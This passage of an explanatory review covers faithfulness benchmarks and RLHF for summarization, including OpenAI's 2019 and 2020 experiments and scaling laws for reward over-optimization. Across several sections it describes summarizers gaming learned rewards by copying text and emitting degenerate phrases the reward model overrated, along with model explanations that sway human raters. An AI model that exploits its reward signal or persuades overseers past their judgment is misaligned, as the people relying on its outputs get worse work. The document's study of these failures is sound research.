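| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The mean matched the human labels better than the minimum did for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks. Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean much less. To check, the researchers labeled 492 sentences by hand and found that the models were wrong on roughly 10 to 29 percent of them, depending on the model and benchmark. They calculated that this error rate was too low to explain the results, assuming that errors in different sentences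 are independent.

The two benchmarks with the clearest results are also the least suitable. AggreFact-Other includes many claims and answers to questions, which are not summaries. HaluEval labels CNN/DailyMail references as faithful and compares them with summaries that a model wrote to contain errors, so its labels are not really raters' judgments. On AggreFact-CNN, which contains ordinary news summaries, only 2 percent of the summaries labeled faithful were suspicious. This is probably an underestimate, since an error counted only if all five models flagged it, but it suggests that the problem is modest on short news summaries.

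The study found a similar pattern within sentences. It used two benchmarks with human labels for 10,270 sentences and had a model split each sentence into separate claims, about five on average. All five models rejected at least one claim in 13.9 percent of the sentences labeled faithful on the first benchmark and 9.8 percent on the second. The researchers reviewed ten of these sentences from each benchmark and confirmed four errors in the first set and five in the second. One sentence stated that a resolution passed with unanimous support, but the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". Another stated that a city would provide land for housing, when officials had only recommended approving the terms. Some raters may have noticed such differences and considered them too small to matter.

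### When people see a model's evidence

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, 2026) rechecked human labels on two sets of news summaries, 235 from QAGS-C and all 1,600 from SummEval. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check every summary, quote the first unsupported passage they found and give a reason. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 41 QAGS-C summaries and 242 SummEval summaries. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242. When both models disagreed with the human label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C (71 percent) and 55 of 63 on SummEval (87 percent).

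| Original label | Both models' verdict | QAGS-C: sided with models | SummEval: sided with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Unfaithful | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Unfaithful | Faithful | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |

A SummEval summary counted as faithful only if all three experts had given it 5 out of 5 for consistency, so in each of the 34 reversals, the adjudicators judged that all three had missed the same error.

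But the adjudicators saw the original label and the models' quotations and reasons before deciding, so a persuasive explanation may have swayed them. The study had no comparison group that judged the same summaries without this evidence. Based on the study's percentages, the adjudicators found the summary unfaithful in 94 of the 101 cases where at least one model quoted a supposed error, compared with 13 of the 40 where only the original label indicated one. The quotations could have raised the rate by pointing to real errors or by making acceptable phrases look wrong.

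The procedure also favored the models. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes decided, and the five included the original label and both models. When the models agreed with each other, they needed only one adjudicator's vote for a majority.

Other experiments show that evidence from a model can both help and mislead raters. Subbiah and colleagues had three new freelancers read a list of possible errors from GPT-4 before judging each summary. This group identified 50 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, compared with 35 for the freelancers who worked sentence by sentence without help, but it also rejected 15 of the 36 faithful ones. In one story, a character says that a woman cursed her to her present life, but the freelancers accepted GPT-4's explanation that the character was not a victim of the curse because its target was her father.

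In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowd workers judge 20 factual claims each. When ChatGPT's explanation reached the correct answer, workers who read it were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for workers who saw only the claims. When the explanation reached the wrong answer, workers who read it did worse than those who saw only the claims, at 35 percent compared with 49 percent. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites several other studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system even when it was wrong, perhaps because people did not examine the explanations closely.

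Workers in Si and colleagues' study relied less on wrong explanations when they saw arguments for both sides. When the two models agreed, Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators saw arguments for only one side, because the original label came without a written argument. The figures of 71 and 87 percent therefore probably overstate how often the models were right, though they are still good evidence that benchmark labels miss real errors. Annotators in the manual review in *Averaging Bias* saw no explanations, and they confirmed 61 of 78 rejected sentences, or 78 percent. Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators accepted 43 of the 44 objections that both models made to summaries labeled faithful. Persuasion may explain some of this difference, though the models in *Averaging Bias* were also smaller and probably made more mistakes.

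### How a false summary wins a comparison

Missed errors matter for training as well as evaluation. Suppose raters compare two summaries of the article about the plane at Caparica. One confidently gives the wrong number of deaths, while the other is accurate but more hesitant. Raters notice the error 40 percent of the time and choose the accurate summary. The other 60 percent of the time, they miss it and choose the false summary because it sounds more confident.

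If raters chose a false summary over an accurate one 60 percent of the time, a reward model trained on their choices would learn to give the false summary the higher score. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because the reward model would only estimate that 60 percent preference more precisely. Taking a majority vote of three independent raters would make the problem worse, since the false summary would then win about 65 percent of the time.

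The example assumes that raters who miss the error always choose the confident summary. More generally:

P(false summary wins) = (1 − share of errors caught) × P(rater who misses the error prefers the false summary)

If raters catch 40 percent of errors and the two summaries sound equally confident, the raters who miss the error choose at random. The false summary then wins only 30 percent of the time, and the reward model learns to favor accuracy. The damage therefore depends on how often errors come with more confident wording and on how many errors raters catch. At the same 40 percent catch rate, raters who miss the error must prefer the false summary more than 83 percent of the time for it to win most comparisons. If raters catch only 10 percent of errors, a preference of 56 percent is enough. On Hosking and colleagues' assertive texts, the crowd caught errors at close to 10 percent of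 the researchers' rate.

Hosking and colleagues found a possible sign of this effect in Llama 2, a model trained on human preferences with reinforcement learning. Its texts sounded more assertive than those of other models with the same quality ratings. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models' training also differed in other ways.

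## Training on preferences, and the 2019 models that learned to copy

Researchers can train a summarizer directly on raters' choices, mistaken ones included. The method has four steps:

1. A language model writes several summaries of each text.
2. Raters read the text and choose the summary they think is best.
3. Researchers train a reward model, which gives each summary a number, so that its numbers predict the raters' choices.
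4. They train the summarizer with reinforcement learning to earn high numbers from the reward model, minus a KL penalty, which is a charge for moving away from the starting model.

They can then sample from the improved summarizer and repeat the steps. People judge summaries only in step 2. After that, the reward model can score far more summaries than anyone could read. In 2019, OpenAI trained each of its summarizers on two million generated summaries, using at most 60,000 human choices.

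### From choices to a score

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, since it has to understand text. Researchers replace the layer that predicts the next token with a new one that produces a single number, r, for a source text and a complete summary. For a pair of summaries, the predicted preference depends only on the gap between their numbers:

P(first preferred) = σ(r_first − r_second), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

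Training adjusts the model to lower this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

| Score gap in favor of the rater's choice | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |

In the earlier example, where raters chose the false summary 60 percent of the time, the loss is lowest when that summary scores 0.41 higher than the accurate one. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss, so researchers have to pick a zero point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero.

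The 2020 conference version of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* prints the reward model's loss without the minus sign. Minimizing that expression would train the model to favor the summaries that raters rejected. A later revision includes the sign, as does *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced the experiment with open code. The 2020 error was only in print, but OpenAI had made a real sign error in its 2019 project. While it was training a model to continue stories cheerfully, a code change reversed the reward. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

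That project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had raters choose the best of four texts, so that they judged more text for each source they read. The formula extends easily:

P(a summary is chosen) = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all four)

If one summary scores 1 and three others score 0, the first has a predicted 48 percent chance of being chosen as the best. OpenAI had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model changed. Many ratings also fell on a few values such as 7 and 8, so a careless rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

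### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In step 4, the summarizer writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the summarizer. PPO makes a summary more probable if it scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse. It also limits how much each update can change the summarizer. Paulus and colleagues had done something similar with ROUGE as the reward, and their summarizer produced fragments that scored well.

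A learned reward also has weaknesses, because the reward model is trained on only a narrow range of summaries. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), early training runs produced empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings, all with inflated rewards. Normalizing the rewards made training more stable but did not improve the summaries.

The KL penalty is meant to keep the summarizer near text for which the reward model's scores mean something. It also discourages the summarizer from producing the same few phrases every time. The penalized reward is

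R = r − β × log(π ÷ π_start)

where π is the probability that the summarizer now gives the summary, π_start is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With r = 2.0, β = 0.05 and a log ratio of 18, R is 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1. A summary with a lower score of 1.5 but a log ratio of only 4 would get 1.3, so training would favor it.

A log ratio of 18 means the summary has become about 66 million times as probable as it was, or about 1.6 times per token for a 40-token summary. The average log ratio over the summarizer's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It was 18 for the smaller of OpenAI's two final models in 2020.

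The penalty restrains training less than one might expect. The summarizer that maximizes the average of R gives each summary a probability proportional to

π_start × e^(r ÷ β)

At the optimum for β = 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies a summary's relative probability by e^20, or about 485 million. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the result depends on how long training runs as well as on β.

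The same formula led to a method without reinforcement learning. Solving it for r gives β × log(π ÷ π_start) plus a term that is the same for every summary of a given text. This term cancels in the difference between two summaries' scores, so researchers can put the log ratios directly into the pair loss and train the summarizer on the comparisons themselves. Huang and colleagues describe this method, direct preference optimization (DPO), as one of the most widely used alternatives. It does not require generating new text during training or keeping three or four models in memory. PPO with a KL penalty has remained a standard baseline, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) tested its new algorithm against it on Reddit summaries.

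### A reward learned from ratings of 2,500 summaries

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a learned reward was better than ROUGE. It used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. One of the five was the reference summary, and the others came from two networks by See and colleagues and two by Paulus and colleagues. Five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1.

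The reward model was a small network on top of BERT that received the article and the summary but not a reference summary. Böhm and colleagues turned the average ratings into pairs and trained the model with the pair loss, which worked slightly better than training it to predict the ratings.

They measured summary-level correlation, or how well a score tracks the ratings of individual summaries. They also checked how well each score identified good summaries, which they defined as those with an average rating of at least 0.5 that were also among the best two for their article.

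| Score | Needs a reference | Correlation with ratings (Spearman) | Share of its picks that were good | Share of good summaries it picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.29 | 39% | 43% |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | 0.26 | 41% | 44% |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.27 | 39% | 43% |
| Similarity of BERT embeddings | Yes | 0.31 | 44% | 48% |
| Learned reward | No | 0.51 | 56% | 61% |

The learned reward was clearly better, although over 40 percent of the summaries it selected were not good. The comparison also somewhat favors the learned reward, because the test summaries came from the same five sources as the training summaries. A model that learned to recognize each source's style could predict part of the ratings from style alone.

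The better test is to train a summarizer on each reward. Böhm and colleagues took Chen and Bansal's system, in which one network selects sentences and another rewrites them, and trained the selecting network with either ROUGE or the learned reward. The version trained on the learned reward had a lower ROUGE-1 score (39.2 versus 40.9) but a higher average human rating (2.20 versus 1.75 on a scale of 1 to 3). It was rated higher on 15 of 20 articles, and the ROUGE version was rated higher on three. Six of the ROUGE version's summaries contained repetition, compared with two of the other version's. The study was small, with 20 articles and three raters, but the two versions differed in little besides the reward.

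Böhm and colleagues also trained an extractive system, which raters preferred to two published ones. This result is harder to credit to the learned reward, because the researchers added a bonus of 0.5 for every sentence the system took from the first three in the article. They chose this value by looking at summaries and judging what worked best.

The learned reward did not affect the rewriting network, which was trained by imitation. One article reported that the boxer Floyd Mayweather was almost two hours late for a workout and that his opponent, Manny Pacquiao, had promised to be on time. The rewritten summary wrongly attributed the promise to Mayweather.

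### GPT-2 with 60,000 choices

In the same year, OpenAI used preferences to train models that generated every word of a summary. Its researchers started with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and trained separate models for TL;DR and CNN/DailyMail. One version was trained from pretrained GPT-2 on preferences alone, without any reference summaries. Another had ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the references, and a third had the same fine-tuning followed by preference training.

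The method had already done well on an easier task, continuing passages of fiction in a positive and happy tone. Raters preferred continuations from a model trained on only 5,000 choices to those of the original GPT-2 88 percent of the time. For summaries, the researchers collected up to 60,000 choices per dataset during training. Raters judged the summarizer's latest outputs as it changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing set of choices.

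For the final evaluation, three raters compared summaries of 1,024 texts from each dataset, and the majority decided the winner. The table shows how often the model trained only on 60,000 preferences won.

| Opponent | TL;DR | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, zero-shot | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then preferences | 80% | 74% |
| References | 96% | 84% |
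| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

The model's summaries beat human-written ones 96 percent of the time but lost to three sentences copied from the source. The researchers found the explanation by checking how many of the summaries' sentences appeared word for word in the source. They also judged 30 summaries per model and dataset for accuracy, counting a summary as accurate only if the source supported all its statements.

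| Summaries | Copied sentences, TL;DR | Copied sentences, CNN/DailyMail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, zero-shot | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Preferences only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then preferences | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| References | 1% | 3% | – | – |

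The model trained on preferences alone became an extractive summarizer, though nothing in its design favored copying. For an article about Solar Impulse 2, a solar-powered plane flying around the world, it copied one sentence about the weather grounding the plane in China and another about an overnight stop that had stretched to two and a half weeks. Both sentences are accurate and readable, but they omit the plane's purpose of promoting renewable energy, which the reference includes.

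The supervised models reworded more than the preference-only models and made many more errors, often by swapping names or wrongly combining sentences. Thirty summaries is a small sample, but the differences are too large to be chance. The researchers judged the summaries themselves and could easily recognize a copied one, and they were uneasy about reporting their own judgments.

The part of the text the model copied varied with how the text began. Overall, 28 percent of its TL;DR summaries and 78 percent of its news summaries opened with the source's first three words. When a post began with a word like "hi" or "so", or a news article with a label such as "Winner:", these figures fell to 0.2 and 1.4 percent, so the researchers called their models "smart copiers". But the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so preference training may have taught the model only to copy.

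The win rates have limits too. The raters came from Scale AI, as did those whose choices had trained the model. Its high win rates therefore show that it learned what these raters chose, and the researchers warned that it could have learned quirks of the rating process as well. Results also varied between training runs. On TL;DR, the model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time, which is hard to explain except as noise.

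### Accuracy or a shortcut?

The researchers offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Raters were instructed to treat a summary as bad if it included information that was not in the text, but the instructions did not discourage copying. GPT-2 already copied a sentence now and then, and the result was usually true, so raters chose it and training made copying more common.

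The other explanation is that raters favored copied sentences because they were quicker to check. A rater who recognizes a sentence from the article can accept it without thinking about what it means. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters wanted to work as quickly as possible and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

Later work supports the premises of both. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), BART models fine-tuned on more extractive summaries received higher faithfulness ratings, but the raters were crowd workers, who may have relied on the same shortcut. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin had people check answers to questions against cited sources. Checking took up to three times as long when the answers were more abstractive, which gives a rater in a hurry good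 reason to prefer copied text.

Accuracy alone can explain why the model began to copy. Only 6 of 30 zero-shot summaries were accurate, so even a very careful rater would often have picked the copied sentence as the only true option. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, produced the same behavior without human raters. They trained a model to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that a checking program found supported. The proportion of copied text rose from 39 to 73 percent, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The answers contained the correct facts less often, although the reward went up.

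OpenAI's summarizers had copied despite a KL penalty, which lowers the reward for text to which the starting model assigns a low probability. Copied text is often quite probable. In about 62 percent of the pairs in the 2020 data where two summaries of a post copied different amounts, the small supervised model gave the higher probability to the one that copied more. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and the model declined to answer more than twice as often. They got better results by rewarding only supported sentences that the model had written itself.

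The evidence for the shortcut comes from comparisons with the reference summaries. According to OpenAI, the researchers found the references accurate and better at capturing the overall message, yet raters preferred lead-3 to them 97 percent of the time on TL;DR and 89 percent on CNN/DailyMail. If the references were accurate, a concern for accuracy can't explain such a strong preference.

This argument is weaker for CNN/DailyMail than it seemed in 2019. In 2020, OpenAI's carefully trained raters also preferred lead-3 to the references, partly because many of the references had omissions or unsupported details. The 2019 raters could therefore have preferred lead-3 even if they had taken no shortcuts.

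The TL;DR dataset is stronger evidence, because the later raters judged extractive summaries of its posts to be poor. Something about the earlier raters or their task, not necessarily haste, must have favored copying. OpenAI had taught the later raters its own idea of a good summary, which included covering the whole post. It had also removed very short and otherwise unsuitable references from the dataset, and its reward model scored these lower on average than the ones it kept, so the 2019 references were probably easier to beat.

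Two other results suggest that raters did not simply choose whatever was copied. On CNN/DailyMail, lead-3 and the trained model both produced summaries made almost entirely of copied sentences, so raters could not have chosen between them by that rule. They preferred lead-3 on 60 percent of 1,024 articles, far too many for chance, so they must have noticed some other difference, perhaps that three consecutive sentences read better than sentences from different places. The appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports the other result. When comparing pairs of summaries by the smaller supervised model, the researchers chose the one that copied more 62 percent of the time, and the raters did so 58 percent of the time. The researchers had no reason to hurry, so copying probably went along with real quality in these summaries. But this model seldom copied whole sentences, so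 the figures are weak evidence of how people judge summaries made entirely of copied sentences.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but the 2019 data aren't enough to determine how much each contributed. One way to separate them would be to have raters choose between a copied sentence that misses the point of the article and an accurate summary in new words. Raters who follow the shortcut would quickly choose the copied sentence, while careful raters would choose the summary. OpenAI didn't report a comparison like this or how long raters spent on each choice.

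### Labels within half an hour

The researchers thought that the quality of the human choices had limited their results, and that collecting the choices during training had made the problem worse. The training program typically needed each batch back within about 30 minutes. Scale AI identified and removed poor raters, but some of their choices had already gone into the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had ended.

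The checks on raters also became less effective as training went on. Scale AI mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed. These used summaries from the original GPT-2, so at first they looked like all the others. Once the summarizer had changed, raters could tell the test questions apart and could in principle have been careful only on those. OpenAI did not report whether anyone did this.

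Collecting choices during training had an advantage, though. A reward model trained only on the original GPT-2's summaries has to score very different ones later. When the researchers collected all 60,000 choices in advance, the resulting summarizer often wrote inaccurate summaries, and it lost on about 65 percent of texts to the one trained with choices collected during training.

This comparison can't test whether time pressure was to blame, because the researchers had collected the advance choices under the same pressure. Time pressure also doesn't explain everything, since the instructions never asked for rewording and a slower rater would have followed the same instructions. The raters' standards also differed from the researchers'. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that raters had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers considered average.

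The researchers proposed collecting a large batch of choices, training on it with the reward model fixed, and then collecting another batch from the new summarizer. This compromise would leave time to check the raters' work between batches, and OpenAI adopted it for the 2020 experiment.

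## The 2020 experiment: better raters, better summaries, and the limits of the reward model

In 2020 OpenAI kept its earlier method of a reward model, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, but changed almost everything else. Raters now received comparisons in large batches rather than labeling them while the model trained. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which gave them less reason to hurry. It also trained them and monitored their work closely. To detect any drift in their standards over the months, OpenAI included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and the references in most batches. The results stayed roughly constant.

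The models were larger too, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters compared with 774 million in 2019. Each model had supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries before preference training. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement learning alone took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days.

The raters' comparisons accumulated over four rounds. The first reward model was trained on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on nearly all of the 64,832 that OpenAI released. Later batches included summaries by models trained using earlier reward models, which added new kinds of text to the training data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* states that the team had no systematic plan for choosing which models to sample from. In about 44 percent of the comparisons, one of the two summaries was the Reddit user's own.

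### Win rates and the correction for length

In the main test, raters chose between a model's summary and the reference. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61 percent of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43 percent. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model won about 70 percent.

The post by the young man going on a date at the beach illustrates the difference. The supervised model's summary mentioned that he was going with a girl he had met a few days ago and asked what to bring and do. The feedback model's summary added that this was his first ever date, that he would be cycling there and that he was nervous and excited, but it left out the girl and ended with "Thanks!"

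Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models beat the supervised ones on all four, most clearly on coverage. The larger feedback model got a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 percent for the reference summaries.

Some of this improvement came from length. The feedback models learned to write close to the limit of 48 tokens, and raters tended to prefer longer summaries. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

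log odds that A beats B = a_A − a_B + b × log(length of A ÷ length of B)

Each source of summaries, such as a model or the Reddit users, has its own number a, and b measures the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves the predicted result for summaries of the same length. For the larger feedback model, this adjustment lowered the win rate from 70 to 65 percent, and the log odds from 0.85 to 0.62. If its summaries were, for example, 25 percent longer than the references, b would be about 1, and doubling a summary's length would double its odds of winning.

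Length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback model and the supervised model of the same size. The regression behind this estimate may overcorrect, because a longer summary can win by including a fact the reader needs, and the regression counts that as an effect of length. It also assumes that extra length helps summaries of every source equally. But when the researchers compared summaries of similar length, the feedback model still beat the supervised one at every length.

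The new models also didn't become extractive summarizers. The researchers measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that appear in the post in the same order. This share was 46 percent for the larger feedback model, 49 percent for the supervised model and 61 percent for the pretrained one. The smaller feedback model copied more than its supervised counterpart, at 53 percent compared with 49. OpenAI had changed the raters, the starting model and the way it collected choices at once, so it's unclear from the experiment which change prevented the copying.

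The raters were trained to apply the researchers' idea of a good summary, so the win rates are weaker evidence of what other readers would prefer.

### News without news training

The researchers then gave CNN/DailyMail articles to the models they had trained on Reddit. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Summaries of news articles | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
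| Pretrained only, with examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Supervised on Reddit, then feedback | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on CNN/DailyMail | 300 | 5.40 |
| References | 314 | 5.54 |

(All four models have 6.7 billion parameters.)

Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries made a pretrained model slightly worse at summarizing news, while training with human feedback on Reddit summaries made it much better. The feedback-trained model's news summaries were nearly as good as those of a model trained on news reference summaries, and little more than half as long. This suggests that it learned something about summarizing in general from the raters' choices.

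OpenAI also reported that, with length controlled, the feedback model's news summaries rated higher than the references, but this relies on a large extrapolation. Among the model's own summaries, each extra 100 characters went with 0.87 points more quality, so a linear fit would predict a score of about 6.5 at the references' length of 314 characters. The model's summaries averaged 175 characters with a standard deviation of 30, which puts the references' length more than four standard deviations above that average, and nobody had seen how good the model's summaries would be at that length.

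The smaller feedback model made some clear mistakes on news. One article was about a crying toddler whose family had to leave a plane. The model wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified", but this was the airline's defense of its own decision. The larger model attributed the claim to the airline and also gave the family's side.

ROUGE scores only partly matched the raters' preferences. On Reddit posts, the feedback models scored slightly below the supervised models, although raters preferred the feedback models. On news, both ROUGE and the raters' judgments favored the feedback models over models supervised on Reddit, but ROUGE scores were much higher for models fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, which had learned the references' style.

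### Testing the reward model with altered summaries

The researchers tested what the reward models had learned by giving them pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be better. In one test, people made small improvements to existing summaries. Other people, who didn't know which version had been edited, preferred the improved one 84.1 percent of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it 82.8 percent of the time, and the smaller model 79.4 percent. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model preferred the original 97.2 percent of the time.

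The reward model did much worse when the improvement made a summary shorter. It scored the improved version higher only 62.6 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. Training on this reward therefore encourages a summarizer to cut unnecessary words less than human readers would want, which probably contributed to the long summaries.

Other tests revealed stranger preferences. The table shows how often each reward model chose the summary that was supposed to be better.

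| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| First three sentences | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | The title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference | Reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Reference | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

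The test with the added question used only posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model still preferred the pointless question about two-thirds of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships, and many of those do ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned that good summaries end with a question. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but was much easier to fool with a repeated title.

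The reward model could also score single corrections wrongly. Changing "a guy" to "my ex" in a summary about an old boyfriend raised the score by 0.69. But in a summary of a post about a friend who smashed the writer's phone on seeing a picture of a tarantula, an editor's correction of "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone" lowered the score by 0.64. Under the formula for preferences, that difference implies a 65 percent chance that the uncorrected version would be preferred.

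The researchers trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised their accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size by about 1.8.

The researchers also checked how often different measures gave the higher score to the summary a rater preferred. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so a measure couldn't do well just by scoring the better model's summaries higher.

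| Measure | Smaller supervised model | Larger supervised model | Larger feedback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| Larger reward model | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54% | 57% | 56% |

On the feedback model's summaries, ROUGE predicted the raters' choice no better than chance. These pairs were harder to judge, as the lower agreement between raters shows, but the reward model still predicted the raters' choice well above half the time, so the summaries did differ in ways that ROUGE did not detect.

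On news articles, the larger reward model agreed with raters 66.5 percent of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9 percent). The researchers took this as evidence that the model generalized to a new kind of text. But their appendix shows that always choosing the longer summary would have matched the raters 62.4 percent of the time, so much of the reward model's success on news could have come from a preference for length.

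### When a higher reward means a worse summary

A reward model that is right about 70 percent of the time can still improve a summarizer, but only up to a point. To find that point, the researchers trained summarizers with different KL penalties on an earlier version of the reward model. Summarizers trained with a weaker penalty moved much farther from the supervised model. The KL divergence was 3.8 with β at 0.10, 9.4 with β at 0.07, and 19.0 with β at 0.05.

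Raters then compared the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With stronger optimization, the predicted quality kept rising but raters liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Paulus and colleagues had seen the same over-optimization with ROUGE, but here the score was learned from human preferences.

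One summarizer reached a KL divergence of 250. Given a post by a 28-year-old who wondered if he was too old to take up gymnastics, it wrote that a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by three question marks, complaints about his fitness and a string of obscenities. Its summary of a post about an employee's replacement who watched Netflix all day at work also used "stubbornly postponees", but mentioned effects on productivity instead of fitness. The researchers noted that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. The summarizer had learned to repeat phrases that the reward model overrated. Raters had no chance to reject such phrases during data collection because no earlier model wrote that way.

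### Best-of-N

Best-of-N is a simpler way to optimize a score. The program samples N summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score, so the model itself never changes. The researchers could also calculate exactly how far this moves the output from the supervised model's usual summaries:

KL = log N − (N − 1) ÷ N

The formula comes from ranking all the summaries the model might write for a post, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single random sample is equally likely to have any rank u. Picking the best of N makes rank u more probable by a factor of N × u^(N−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor. Log u averages −1/N among the summaries picked this way, so the KL divergence is log N − (N−1)/N. For N = 8, the natural logarithm of 8 is 2.08 and 7/8 is 0.88, so the KL divergence is 1.2. For N = 512 it is only 5.2.

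Best-of-N allows a fair comparison of metrics because any score can rank the same samples. The researchers applied it to ROUGE and three reward models, with N as high as 2,048. Raters preferred the summaries chosen by the reward models to those chosen by ROUGE, whose quality peaked at a smaller N. A score that picks better summaries from this many samples is more useful than one that only correlates with ratings of finished summaries.

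When best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, raters found their summaries about equally good, but reinforcement learning had moved much farther from the supervised model in KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore a good measure of optimization only within one method.

### How over-optimization scales

Human judgments cost too much to trace these curves in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, which scored answers to many kinds of instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's preference labels. They then optimized against a smaller model and used the gold score as a stand-in for true quality.

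With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two simple formulas:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how soon it falls. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 and takes about 1,400 samples. The score returns to zero at a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

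Larger reward models had a smaller β, so people could optimize against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Using a larger version of the model being optimized, which plays the summarizer's role in these experiments, hardly changed where the gold score peaked.

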